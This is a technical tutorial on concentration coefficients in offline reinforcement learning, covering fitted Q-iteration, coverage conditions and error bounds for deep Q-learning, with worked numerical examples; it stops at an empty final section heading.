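# Concentration coefficients in offline reinforcement learning and exponential dependence on the horizon

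## What is offline Q-learning, and why does the source of the data matter?

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns to make a sequence of decisions from a fixed set of records. Another decision rule, such as a doctor's habits or an older version of a program, produced those records, and the algorithm cannot try anything new while it learns. The number of records needed to find a good decision rule depends heavily on how well they cover the situations that the new rule will lead to, and on how many decisions are in the sequence. Concentration coefficients are the standard measure of that coverage.

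Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish offline learning from two older settings. In online learning, the learner collects data using its current decision rule. In off-policy learning, it adds data from each new rule to a pool that still holds data from earlier rules. In offline learning, the data is collected once, using one rule, and the learned rule is used only after training is over. The case for accepting this restriction is strongest when the environment includes people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of patients, students and users of a recommender system, whom nobody can simulate accurately and whom experiments can harm.

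### Decision processes and Q-functions

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the policy used to collect the data, and the target policy is the one to evaluate or learn. An episode is one run of the process, the horizon H is the number of decisions in it, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

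Suppose a workshop machine is either sound or worn on each of three days, so H = 3. Every morning the operator either runs or services it. Running a sound machine earns 10 and leaves it worn the next day with probability one half. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Servicing earns nothing, but the machine is sound the next day.

The Q-function Qₕ(s, a) is the expected return from day h onwards if the operator takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state and E the average over the possible next states:

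Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

The agent earns nothing after the last day, so Q₄ = 0, and we can use the equation to fill in the rest of the table from right to left.

| State and action | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, run | 23.5 | 17 | 10 |
| Sound, service | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| Worn, run | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Worn, service | 17 | 10 | 0 |

The operator should service a worn machine on day 2. This earns nothing that day, but a sound machine is worth 10 on day 3, whereas running the worn one earns 4 on each day, or 8 in total. Servicing it on day 3 would be a waste.

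Many papers study problems with no final step. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which acts as an effective horizon of about 100 decisions when γ = 0.99. The same function Q then applies at every step, and the Bellman equation becomes Q = TQ. The Bellman operator T maps any function f to its one-step backup, (Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ].

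### Fitted Q-iteration and deep Q-learning

Filling in the table required the transition probabilities, but an offline learner has only records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name fitted Q-iteration to a procedure that estimates the unknown averages by regression. In the machine example, it starts with day 3 and regresses the observed rewards on state and action to get an estimate Q̂₃. Each record from day 2 then gets a target equal to its reward plus the largest value of Q̂₃ in the next state. If Q̂₃ is right, a record of running a sound machine has a target of 20 when the machine stayed sound and 14 when it wore out. Least squares fits the mean, 17, which is the correct entry. The procedure then repeats this step for day 1, using Q̂₂.

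*Lifting the Veil* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the finite-horizon problem this way, as one least-squares problem per decision, solved from the last back to the first. With discounting, the procedure is the same except that the analyst chooses when to stop, because the Nth regression accounts for N steps of reward. Even with perfect regressions, stopping after N rounds can lose up to 2γᴺB/(1−γ)² in value, where B is the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99 and B = 1, pushing that bound below 0.1 takes about 1,200 rounds.

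Deep Q-learning uses a neural network as the regression function. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on seven video games, with the last four screen images as input and one output per action. Their program kept the most recent million frames of play in a "replay memory". At each step it drew 32 stored transitions at random and took one gradient step towards the target, which was the reward plus the discounted best next value. Later versions added a target network, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes as a copy of the network that supplies the targets and is updated only at fixed intervals.

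Because the copy is frozen, the targets stay fixed until the next copy, and training the network is an ordinary regression, much as in fitted Q-iteration. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace the replay memory with independent draws from a fixed distribution and assume that the network reaches its best possible fit before the next copy. Under these assumptions, each interval between copies is one round of fitted Q-iteration. Their analysis also explains why freezing the copy helps. If the targets moved with the network, the expected loss would include the variance of the targets, which depends on the weights being trained, so minimising the loss would favour functions with steady targets over correct ones. With the copy frozen, that variance is constant and doesn't affect which function minimises the loss.

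The reduction ignores that real training takes single gradient steps on a problem with many local minima, with no guarantee of reaching the best fit. More importantly, it ignores where the data come from. In the Atari experiments, the program chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, and otherwise took the action that the current network rated highest. If the network overrated an action, the program soon took it, and the poor result went into the replay memory. An offline learner gets no such correction, and Levine and colleagues report that many methods that can reuse old data often fail when they have no other data.

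### Distribution shift

Regression theory guarantees a small average error on data distributed like the training data. But the learned policy's actions affect which states it visits, so the distribution of states and actions it encounters can be very different from the training distribution.

Suppose the workshop's log comes from an operator who started with a sound machine, always ran it when it was sound, and serviced it only one time in ten when it was worn. Of the day-2 records, 50% show a sound machine running, 45% a worn machine running and 5% a worn machine in service. A policy's occupancy is the distribution of states and actions it visits. On day 2, the optimal policy's occupancy is 50% running a sound machine and 50% servicing a worn one. The log therefore has the fewest records of servicing a worn machine, the action that matters most for improving on the old operator.

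An identity that Lin and colleagues use shows why averages over the log are the wrong measure of error. A policy's expected return falls short of the optimal return by the expected sum, over the policy's own episodes, of the gaps between the best Q-value and the Q-value of the action taken. For instance, always running the machine loses 2 whenever the machine is worn on day 2. That happens half the time, so the policy loses 1 on average (22.5 against 23.5). A learned policy takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, so its gap in any state is at most the estimation error at that action plus the error at the best action. Both errors matter in the states that the learned policy reaches, even if those states are rare in the log.

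Taking a maximum makes errors worse because it picks out overestimates. Suppose a few odd records led to an estimated value of 6 for servicing a worn machine on day 3, when the true value is 0. The learned policy would then service the machine on the last day and forgo a reward of 4. The error would also carry into the day-2 regression, because its targets for a worn machine would contain a 6 instead of a 4.

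A short inequality links the error under the data to the error elsewhere. Let f(x) be the error at the state-action pair x, let D be the data distribution and ν any other distribution, and let C be the largest value of the density ratio ν(x)/D(x). Then the mean squared error under ν satisfies

Σ ν(x) f(x)² = Σ [ν(x)/D(x)] · D(x) f(x)²

≤ C · Σ D(x) f(x)²,

and the last sum is the mean squared error under the data. Jiang and Xie state the same fact for other powers of the error, with the convention that a positive probability divided by zero is infinite. If the target policy visits a pair that the data never contain, C is infinite and the inequality promises nothing.

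In the workshop, the ratio on day 2 is 0.5/0.05 = 10 for servicing a worn machine, 1 for running a sound one and 0 for running a worn one, so C = 10. Suppose the estimate is off by 2 for servicing a worn machine and exact for the other pairs. The mean squared error is then 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 under the data and 0.5 × 4 = 2 under the optimal policy, which is ten times as much. If the error of 2 were instead on running a sound machine, both figures would be 2, and the bound of 20 would be ten times too large. The bound has to cover the worst case because nobody knows in advance where the error will lie. A maximum ratio of 10 multiplies the root mean squared error by at most √10, or about 3.2. A concentration coefficient is a bound on such ratios that holds for all the policies an analysis has to consider.

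The distribution D is something of an idealisation. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of dataset. The first is a log of whole episodes generated by a behaviour policy. The second is a set of independent draws from a fixed distribution, which may contain states that no earlier record leads to. Successive records of one episode depend on each other, so many proofs assume independent draws instead.

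### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Fitted Q-iteration can fail even with good coverage if the regression uses the wrong class of functions. The natural requirement is realizability, which means that the class contains the value function to be learned. A realizable class and enough well-spread data suffice for supervised learning, where the labels are given, but not for fitted Q-iteration. The standard counterexample, which Jiang and Xie credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, has only two states.

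The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both is zero, and there are no actions to choose between. The function class has one parameter w and assigns the value w to the first state and 2w to the second. It is realizable, with w = 0. Now let half the data come from each state, in unlimited supply. From either state the next state is the second, so every target equals γ · 2w, and the next parameter w′ minimises

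(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w′ = (6/5)γw, so the estimate grows in every round for any γ above 5/6. At γ = 0.95 it grows by 14% a round and is about 700 times its starting value after 50 rounds, even with infinite data and exact optimisation.

Whether the estimate diverges in this example also depends on where the data come from. *TD Convergence* (2023) analyzes a variant in which the second state has a small chance ε of ending the episode. Updating on data from the second state alone multiplies the parameter by (1 − ε)γ, which shrinks it, while updating on data from the first state alone multiplies it by 2γ. In the original version with γ = 0.95, the estimate diverges once more than 2/11 of the data come from the first state. An episode that starts in the first state spends only 5% of its discounted time there, so data in those proportions would have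 led to the right answer. Yet the evenly split data cover both states well, since each state has half of the data and no density ratio can exceed 2.

The blow-up occurs because the class cannot represent the function that each regression should fit. The backup of (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2γw), which has the same value in both states, and the only such function in the class is zero. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that Tf belong to the class for every f in it. Repeated regression needs this condition because the correct answer in each round is the backup of the previous estimate, which could be any function in the class. Restricting the regression method can also prevent the blow-up. Ernst and colleagues prove convergence for methods that average the targets with weights that stay fixed across rounds, such as nearest neighbours, though in their experiments a type of randomised tree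 without that guarantee performed consistently better.

Completeness is an awkward assumption because adding functions to a class can destroy it, though adding them never destroys realizability, as Chen and Jiang (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. In the two-state example, the class containing only the zero function is both realizable and complete, but adding the functions with other values of w makes it incomplete. A practitioner whose network fits badly therefore cannot count on a larger network to help. For deep Q-learning, Fan and colleagues use an approximate version of completeness. They assume that the backup of every network in the class is a composition of smooth functions, which networks of suitable size can approximate closely, and they show that this assumption holds when the rewards and transition probabilities are smooth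 enough.

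## What does a concentration coefficient measure, and what does it demand?

A density ratio C turns a small average error on the logged data into a bound on the error under another distribution. The bound applies to a specified set of distributions, and published coefficients differ mainly in which set they use. Some cover every transition that the environment could make, while others cover only the states and actions that one good policy visits. Covering a larger set is a stronger condition, so fewer datasets and environments meet it.

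### Bounds on transitions

The most demanding version compares the data with single transitions. It goes back to Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*. Let D(s) be the share of the data in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The one-step coefficient is

C = max over s, a, s′ of P(s′ | s, a) / D(s′).

The concentration coefficient is small when every action spreads the probability of the next state over many states. With uniform data over N states, it equals N times the largest transition probability. It is therefore 1 if every action leads to a uniformly random state, and N if even one action taken in some state always leads to the same next state.

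*Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) works out an intermediate case. A car owner decides in each period whether to keep or replace the car, and the wear added in each period is random, with an exponential density. With uniform data over the range of wear, the coefficient is about 6. The example also shows why the coefficient is useful. Older bounds on the loss of the resulting policy used a constant times the largest error over all states. The loss is also bounded by the same constant times the product of the coefficient and the mean absolute error. The cost function here has jumps that Munos's smooth cosine functions cannot fit, so the largest error stayed at 12.4 when Munos went from 200 sample points and 20 cosine functions to 2,000 points and 40 functions, while the coefficient times the mean absolute error fell from 0.37 to 0.055.

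Actions with certain outcomes are a problem for this definition. In a continuous state space, an action that always leads to a single point makes the ratio infinite under uniform data. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, point out that the one-step bound therefore excludes completely or partially deterministic problems. Their main results use a weaker condition, on where the process can be after m steps. If episodes start from a distribution ν, the m-step coefficient is

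c(m) = max over π₁, …, πₘ and s of Pr(sₘ = s | π₁, …, πₘ) / D(s).

The policy may change at every step because fitted Q-iteration produces a new greedy policy in each round, and an error from an early round passes through the policies of all later rounds. Munos combines the steps into two discounted averages:

C₁ = (1 − γ) Σ γᵐ c(m), summed from m = 0, and

C₂ = (1 − γ)² Σ m γᵐ⁻¹ c(m), summed from m = 1.

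C₁ appears in the bounds for a single value function with a small Bellman error, which is the gap between a value estimate and its one-step backup. C₂ appears in the bounds for repeated regression. Each coefficient is a weighted average of ratios at future steps, with weights that add up to 1. At γ = 0.99, the weighted average number of steps ahead is 99 for C₁ and 199 for C₂, so ratios far in the future count heavily.

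A bound on the one-step coefficient also holds for every later step. The last move puts a probability of at most C · D(s) on state s, whatever the distribution just before it. So c(m) ≤ C for every m ≥ 1, and C₂ is also at most C because it is an average.

The reverse is false. Suppose that every policy permutes the N states, so each state has one successor and one predecessor. A uniform start then stays uniform and every c(m) is 1 under uniform data, but the one-step coefficient is N. Munos gives a less artificial example, a chain of N states in a row. Each action moves the process one state left or right with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is, and the process never leaves an end state. If a policy always goes left, probability accumulates at the left end, but only as fast as it arrives from the neighbouring state. From a uniform start, c(m) is therefore at most 1 + 0.9m.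 With a million states and γ = 0.99, the one-step coefficient is a million, but C₂ is at most about 180.

The averages can be finite even if c(m) grows without limit, as long as the discount weights shrink faster than c(m) grows. Munos and Szepesvári relate the growth rate of log c(m) per step to the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of instability in dynamical systems. C₂ is finite when this rate is below log(1/γ). At γ = 0.99, c(m) can grow by up to about 1% a step.

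### From every policy to one

An offline log records actions as well as states, so what matters is its coverage of pairs. Chen and Jiang call a distribution over pairs admissible if some policy, possibly one that changes from step to step, produces it at some step. Their coefficient is the smallest C for which

ν(s, a) ≤ C · D(s, a) for every admissible ν and every pair (s, a).

The concentration coefficient C is the largest c(m) over all steps, computed for state-action pairs instead of states. All-policy coverage means that C is finite. If the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least 1/L in every state, replacing states with pairs multiplies a ratio by at most L.

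Covering the occupancy of a single policy π is much easier. With discounting, the occupancy dπ(s, a) is the sum over steps m of (1 − γ)γᵐ times the probability that π is at the pair (s, a) at step m. Jiang and Xie bound the error in estimating the return of π with

C(π) = max over (s, a) of dπ(s, a) / D(s, a).

The occupancy averages over steps with the same weights as C₁, so C(π) cannot exceed the version of C₁ for pairs. For a finite horizon, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the two policies step by step and takes the largest ratio at any step. In the workshop, the optimal policy's largest ratio is 1 on day 1, 10 on day 2 and 2.5 on day 3, so the coefficient is 10. The day 3 ratio is 2.5 because the optimal policy has a sound machine to run that day in 75% of episodes, against 30% in the log. The coefficient can never be below 1, since both distributions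 add up to 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes data with a coefficient close to 1 for the optimal policy as expert data.

The all-policy coefficient of the same log is infinite because some policies would service a sound machine and the operator never did. Servicing a sound machine is always a mistake, but all-policy coverage still requires records of it. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) makes this objection using an example with two slot-machine arms. If most of the data come from the good arm, finding it should be easy, yet the all-policy coefficient also includes the policy that pulls the bad arm. With one record in a thousand from the bad arm, the all-policy coefficient is 1,000, while the coefficient for the good arm alone is 1.001.

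Analyses of fitted Q-iteration require coverage of more than one policy because their error bounds involve both the optimal policy and the one that the algorithm returns. The returned policy depends on chance in the data, so it can't be known in advance. Jiang and Xie therefore take the maximum of C(π) over all the policies that the algorithm could return. Some guarantees need only single-policy coverage, but they apply to algorithms that choose their policy more cautiously.

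### Averaging the ratio

A maximum can be large because of a pair that hardly matters. Suppose that a policy visits some pair once in a thousand decisions and the log contains it once in a million records. The ratio is 1,000, but an error at that pair affects only one decision in a thousand. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replace the maximum with the root mean square of the ratio under the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why this works. For an error f and a distribution ν,

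Σ ν(x) |f(x)| ≤ √( Σ D(x) [ν(x)/D(x)]² ) · √( Σ D(x) f(x)² ).

The sum under the first root is the average of ν/D under ν, so it cannot exceed the maximum of ν/D. The rare pair adds only 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. For the optimal policy in the workshop on day 2, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, while the maximum is 10. In exchange, the inequality bounds only the mean absolute error under ν, not the mean squared error, but a policy's expected loss depends on the mean error.

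Using the root mean square of the ratio instead of its maximum gains nothing when a policy spends its time exactly where the ratio is largest. Farahmand and colleagues simulate a chain of 1,000 states in which a policy drifts towards state 1, with uniform data. The maximum ratio climbs towards 1,000 and the root mean square towards √1,000, or about 32. The bound on the mean error uses the square root of the maximum but the root mean square itself, so both versions multiply the root mean squared error by about 32. The paper puts the new multiplier at the fourth root of the number of states N, which cannot be right in general. An estimate that is off by 1 in state 1 alone has a root mean squared error of 1/√N under uniform data and a mean error of 1 under a policy that has settled there, so the multiplier must be at least √N. This objection does not affect another improvement in the paper.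 For value iteration, the paper's coefficients involve the optimal policy and one other policy, whereas c(m) allows a new policy at every step.

### The definitions in order

Most of these definitions give different values on the halving map, a problem that can be worked out by hand. A state is a number between 0 and 1, and every step halves it, whatever the action. The data and the starting state are both uniform. After m steps the state is uniform between 0 and 2⁻ᵐ, where its density is 2ᵐ and the density of the data is 1, so c(m) = 2ᵐ. The table lists the coefficients from most to least demanding, with their values in this problem for γ = 0.4.

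| Coefficient | What the data must cover | Halving map, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | The outcome of every transition | Infinite |
| All-policy, step by step | Every step of every sequence of policies | Infinite |
| Discounted average C₁ | The same, with less weight on later steps | 3 |
| Largest C(π) | The occupancy of every policy | 3 |
| C(π) for one policy | The occupancy of that policy | 3 |
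| Mean square for one policy | The same occupancy, with the ratio averaged | 1.24 |

A bound on any coefficient in the table implies a bound on all those below it, with two adjustments for the one-step coefficient. That coefficient covers only states, so its bound must be multiplied by a factor of L to cover state-action pairs. No transition produces the starting distribution, so its ratio must be bounded separately. The mean-square entry is the mean of the squared ratio, without the square root.

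The all-policy coefficient is infinite here because an unlimited number of steps brings the state arbitrarily close to 0. With H decisions, it is 2ᴴ⁻¹, the ratio at the last decision. The discounted coefficients are finite only because γ = 0.4 corresponds to an effective horizon of less than two decisions. C₁ and C(π) become infinite at γ = 0.5, and the mean-square version becomes infinite at about γ = 0.71.

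Bounding the probability ratios of whole episodes is a stronger condition than bounding C(π) by the same constant. If no episode is more than C times as probable under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, then the ratio for any state-action pair at any step is also at most C, because the probability of visiting the pair at that step is the sum of the probabilities of the episodes that do so.

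### Exploratory data and an environment that doesn't branch

A small all-policy coefficient requires exploratory data and an environment that does not let policies spread over too many distinct places. With uniform data on a finite problem, the coefficient is at most the number of state-action pairs, because no policy's probability on a pair exceeds 1 and the data give each pair a probability of 1/(number of pairs). Some problems reach this limit. For example, if one policy sends every state to the same state and always takes the same action there, all of its probability ends up on a single pair.

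This bound is useful only when the number of pairs is small. A machine with 20 on-off sensors has about a million states, and with four actions it has over four million pairs. Chen and Jiang also note that with uniform data the coefficient can grow with the number of pairs, which makes the guarantee practically meaningless in large problems. Every finite problem has a finite coefficient for suitable data, so the real assumption is that the coefficient is not too large.

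In the halving map, the problem is the data. After 20 steps, the process is certain to be in an interval that contains about one record in a million. An estimate that is off by 1 in that interval and exact elsewhere has a mean squared error of about 0.000001 under the data and 1 under the process. The root mean square of the ratio still grows as 2 to the power m/2, so averaging only halves the exponent.

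Data that follow the process can give a much smaller coefficient than data spread evenly over the state space. If the log contains whole episodes of H decisions instead of uniform draws, each step supplies 1/H of the records. The data density is then at least 1/H times the density of the process at any step, so the coefficient is at most H. With 21 decisions, the coefficient falls from about a million to at most 21.

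In a tree with H left-or-right decisions, the concentration coefficient is at least 2ᴴ for any data distribution. Suppose every turn leads to a node that no other route reaches. The last decision then has 2ᴴ possible node-action pairs, and for each pair some policy reaches it with probability 1. The data's probabilities for these pairs add up to at most 1, so at least one pair has a probability of 2⁻ᴴ or less. For the policy that always reaches that pair, the ratio of its probability to the data's is at least 2ᴴ. For H = 20, the coefficient is therefore at least 1,048,576.

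In the tree, the smallest possible coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon because one dataset has to cover all paths, and paths that split never meet again. A large number of possible plans doesn't cause this growth by itself. Over 30 days, the workshop operator has about a billion sequences of running and servicing to choose from, but they all lead back to the same two states, so a log spread evenly over the four state-action pairs on each day keeps the ratio at 4 or less. Single-policy coverage is still possible in the tree, since a log that follows the best path has a coefficient of 1 for the best policy.

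### Why some condition of this kind is needed

Chen and Jiang use the tree to prove that offline learning is impossible in general without some restriction on the environment. Any learner fails if the log lacks the important actions, so they let the learner pick the data distribution to rule out this trivial cause of failure.

Their tree has A actions at each node and a depth H of about 1/(1 − γ). Every leaf gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except for one that gives 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. To find a good policy, the learner has to find that leaf among Aᴴ leaves. Telling it apart from another leaf takes on the order of 1/ε² reward samples, and the total number of samples grows as Aᴴ ln(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For two actions, 20 decisions and ε = 0.1, the factor Aᴴ/ε² is about 100 million. Discounting doesn't explain the difficulty, since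 over this depth it shrinks the reward at a leaf only by a factor of about e.

The transitions are deterministic and known, so the learner could reach any leaf and collect any dataset. The lower bound holds even for a learner that explores step by step and adapts to what it observes, which includes an offline learner with hand-picked data as a special case.

The function classes also satisfy realizability and completeness, because one contains the optimal Q-function of every tree in the family and another contains all the backups of those functions. Sample-size guarantees depend on the logarithms of the class sizes, which are only H ln A for the first class and at most 2H ln A for the second. This leaves the coefficient as the source of the difficulty. In Chen and Jiang's own guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, the number of records grows in proportion to C, and C is at least Aᴴ in the tree,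 so the guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result.

The theorem shows that some restriction is necessary, but the density ratio need not be the right thing to restrict, because some problems with an enormous coefficient are easy. Suppose that every turn in the binary tree earns an immediate reward that depends only on the turn's depth and direction. The coefficient is still at least 2ᴴ, because it doesn't depend on rewards. But 2H average rewards, one for each depth and direction, are enough to find the best policy. For H = 20, that is 40 averages, and a log of 200 random episodes has about 100 records for each. The learner needs a function class that ignores the rest of the path, which is the idea behind coverage conditions based on features.

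### Why the coefficient is usually unknown

With a single decision and no states, the coefficient is easy to compute, because the ratio for an action is 1 divided by the action's share of the data. With several decisions, the numerator is the probability that a policy reaches a state, which depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Estimating that probability requires good data on all the states along the way, but the coefficient was supposed to measure whether the data there are good. The all-policy version also takes a maximum over every policy, most of which nobody has run. Farahmand and colleagues remark that such coefficients are difficult to compute for general decision processes, and Munos says much the same about finding upper bounds for them.

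A finite log can also leave the size of the ratio very uncertain. Suppose the target policy visits a state-action pair in half of its decisions. If the pair makes up one record in a million under the data distribution, the ratio is 500,000. If the behaviour policy never produces it, the ratio is infinite. A log of 10,000 records will contain no example of the pair in the second case and, with 99% probability, none in the first. In a continuous state space, the log may never contain the same state twice, so estimating D from record counts requires further assumptions about smoothness.

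Probability ratios for whole episodes are easier to obtain. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and leave a product of H ratios of action probabilities. An analyst who knows the behaviour policy can calculate this product for any recorded episode and any target policy. But Jiang and Xie stress that the product can grow exponentially with H in problems where C(π) stays small.

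Fitted Q-iteration doesn't take C as an input, so a practitioner can run it without knowing C. But to calculate a number from the guarantee, they need outside knowledge of the environment. Munos could calculate the value of 6 for the car because the example included a formula for the density of the wear.

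## How does the coefficient enter error bounds for deep Q-learning?

In the standard bounds, the learned policy's loss is at most a regression error times a multiplier, plus a term for stopping after a finite number of rounds. The regression error depends on the network and the number of records. The multiplier depends on the discount factor and the concentration coefficient, and it converts average error on the data into loss in the episodes the learned policy produces. Fan and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a simplified version of deep Q-learning.

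### The algorithm and its assumptions

The algorithm runs K rounds of fitted Q-iteration, drawing n new records independently from the data distribution D for each round. After the last round it returns the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value. Drawing new records simplifies the proof because the network that sets the targets is independent of the records used to fit the next network.

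A state is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and there are A possible actions, each with its own network. Every hidden unit applies max(u, 0). The weights lie between −1 and 1, and most are zero. The outputs stay within ±V, where V = B/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return and B is the largest reward.

Fan and colleagues assume that the backup of every network is a composition of Hölder smooth functions. Hölder smoothness has an index β, where 1 roughly means a bounded slope and a higher index means bounded higher derivatives as well. When rewards and transition probabilities are smooth, averaging over next states makes the backup smooth even for a jagged network. Deterministic transitions involve no averaging, but they argue that the assumption can still hold because each network has a bounded slope. However, their theorem needs one bound for the whole class, and the steepest slope in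 the class grows with the depth and width of the networks, so the deterministic case needs an extra limit on slopes.

The coverage assumption uses a root-mean-square version of the m-step coefficient c(m). Let ν be the distribution of state-action pairs on which we measure the loss, and let x stand for a pair. Starting from ν and following the policies π₁, …, πₘ, the process is at some pair xₘ after m steps. Then

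κ(m) = max over π₁, …, πₘ of √( Σ D(x) [Pr(xₘ = x)/D(x)]² ), and

φ = (1 − γ)² Σ m γᵐ⁻¹ κ(m), summed from m = 1.

The analysis assumes that φ is finite. φ is a weighted average of the coefficients κ(m), with the same weights as the discounted average C₂. Each κ(m) is at most √c(m), where c(m) is computed for state-action pairs. Each κ(m) is also at least 1, so φ is at least 1.

### The main theorem

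Let Q* be the optimal Q-function and Q^π the expected return when policy π chooses all later actions. If π̂ is the policy returned after K rounds, then for large enough n,

Σ ν(x) |Q*(x) − Q^π̂(x)| ≤ c₀ · [φγ/(1 − γ)²] · A · (log n)^(1+2ξ) · n^(−(1−α)/2) + 4γᴷ⁺¹B/(1 − γ)².

Here c₀ and ξ > 1 are constants, and ξ sets the size of the networks. Their depth is at most of order (log n)^ξ, their width is at most of order n^ξ, and the number of nonzero weights is of order n^α (log n)^ξ. The exponent α describes how hard the backups are to fit. If the jth function in the composition has smoothness βⱼ and depends on at most tⱼ of its inputs, then α is the largest value of tⱼ/(2βⱼ* + tⱼ) over all j. The adjusted smoothness βⱼ* is βⱼ multiplied by min(βₗ, 1) for every later function l in the composition.

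The first term is the statistical error, which comes from having finitely many records and an imperfect network class. In the simplest case, where the backup is a single function of all d coordinates with smoothness β, this error falls as n^(−β/(2β+d)) with n records per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. No regression method can improve on that rate for such functions in general. For d = 20 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/12. With a million records per round, this factor is still 0.32, and halving it takes 4,096 times as many records. If the backup is instead a sum of single-coordinate functions with the same smoothness, the exponent is −2/5 and halving the error takes only 5.7 times as many records.

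The coefficient multiplies this slowly falling error, so a larger coefficient can require much more data. In the 20-dimensional example, doubling φ also requires 4,096 times as many records for the same guarantee.

The second term is the algorithmic error, the loss from stopping after K rounds. It doesn't depend on φ and is about twice the earlier bound for perfect regressions, so at γ = 0.99 and B = 1 it takes about 1,280 rounds to fall below 0.1. Because the analysis assumes new records in each round, an offline learner with a log of a million records would have to split it into 1,280 parts, leaving about 780 records for each regression. Fan and colleagues note that an earlier technique for data from a single long trajectory extends their analysis to reusing one fixed dataset.

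The statistical error also depends more strongly on the horizon than the formula shows. The regression targets can be as large as V = B/(1 − γ), and the constant c₀ absorbs that factor. The statistical term therefore grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)³, even with φ held fixed.

### How regression errors accumulate

The proof first bounds the error of one regression. The mean squared error under D is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between the backup and the closest network in the class. The second is V²/n times the logarithm of the number of networks needed to approximate all the others, which measures the size of the class. Extra weights reduce the first term and increase the second, and the two balance at about n^α nonzero weights. In the 20-dimensional example with a million records, that is about 100,000 weights, ignoring constants and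 logarithms.

The rest of the proof tracks these errors across rounds. Let Qₖ be the estimate after round k, and let eₖ = TQₖ₋₁ − Qₖ be that round's regression error. A policy's transition operator replaces a function by its average value at the next state-action pair under that policy. Let P* be the operator for the optimal policy and Pₖ the operator for the greedy policy of Qₖ.

**One round.** Because Q* = TQ*, the new error is Q* − Qₖ₊₁ = TQ* − TQₖ + eₖ₊₁. Both backups contain a maximum over actions. Using the optimal policy's action in place of the maximum can only lower TQₖ, and using the greedy action of Qₖ can only lower TQ*. This gives an upper and a lower bound:

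γPₖ(Q* − Qₖ) + eₖ₊₁ ≤ Q* − Qₖ₊₁ ≤ γP*(Q* − Qₖ) + eₖ₊₁.

Using these inequalities repeatedly applies a product of operators to each error. After three rounds, the first error appears as γ²P*P*e₁ in the upper bound and as γ²P₂P₁e₁ in the lower bound. The maximum in κ(m) covers products like P₂P₁, which involve the greedy policies of different rounds.

**From estimates to a policy.** Let Q̂ be the last estimate and P̂ the operator for its greedy policy π̂. Then

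Q* − Q^π̂ ≤ γ(P* − P̂)(Q* − Q̂) + γP̂(Q* − Q^π̂).

The first term is the loss from choosing the next action with Q̂ instead of Q*. The second is the loss at later steps, so we can apply the inequality to it repeatedly. Each application adds a factor of γ and one more transition under π̂.

Each term involving an error eᵢ is γᵐ times a product of m transition operators applied to eᵢ. Averaging the product over ν gives the mean of eᵢ over the state-action pairs that some sequence of policies reaches after m steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error over these pairs is at most κ(m) times the root mean squared error under the data distribution D.

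**Counting.** The last round's error can appear at any distance m ≥ 1, the error of the round before it at any m ≥ 2, and so on. At distance m there are therefore errors from min(m, K) rounds, each with one product from the upper bound and one from the lower. If ε is the largest root mean squared error of any round, the average loss is at most

2ε Σ min(m, K) γᵐ κ(m) + 4γᴷ⁺¹B/(1 − γ)² ≤ 2γφε/(1 − γ)² + 4γᴷ⁺¹B/(1 − γ)².

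The factor m in the definition of φ comes from the count. The last term comes from the starting estimate, which can be wrong by up to 2V everywhere.

At γ = 0.99 the multiplier of ε is 19,800φ. With perfect coverage (φ = 1) and a root mean squared error of 0.01, the first term is 198. For B = 1 no policy can lose more than 200, so the guarantee is nearly vacuous even though the regression error is only V/10,000. This is partly because the proof adds up absolute errors, which leaves out any cancellation between them.

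The multiplier φ stays the same if the regressions use a different method. In an appendix, Fan and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect fit and train two-layer networks by stochastic gradient descent. Very wide networks keep most of their weights close to the random starting values, which makes training nearly a linear problem. Each round's error then falls in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of hidden units, if the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to the number of units. Halving the error therefore takes 256 times as many units and steps.

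### How fast the coefficient may grow

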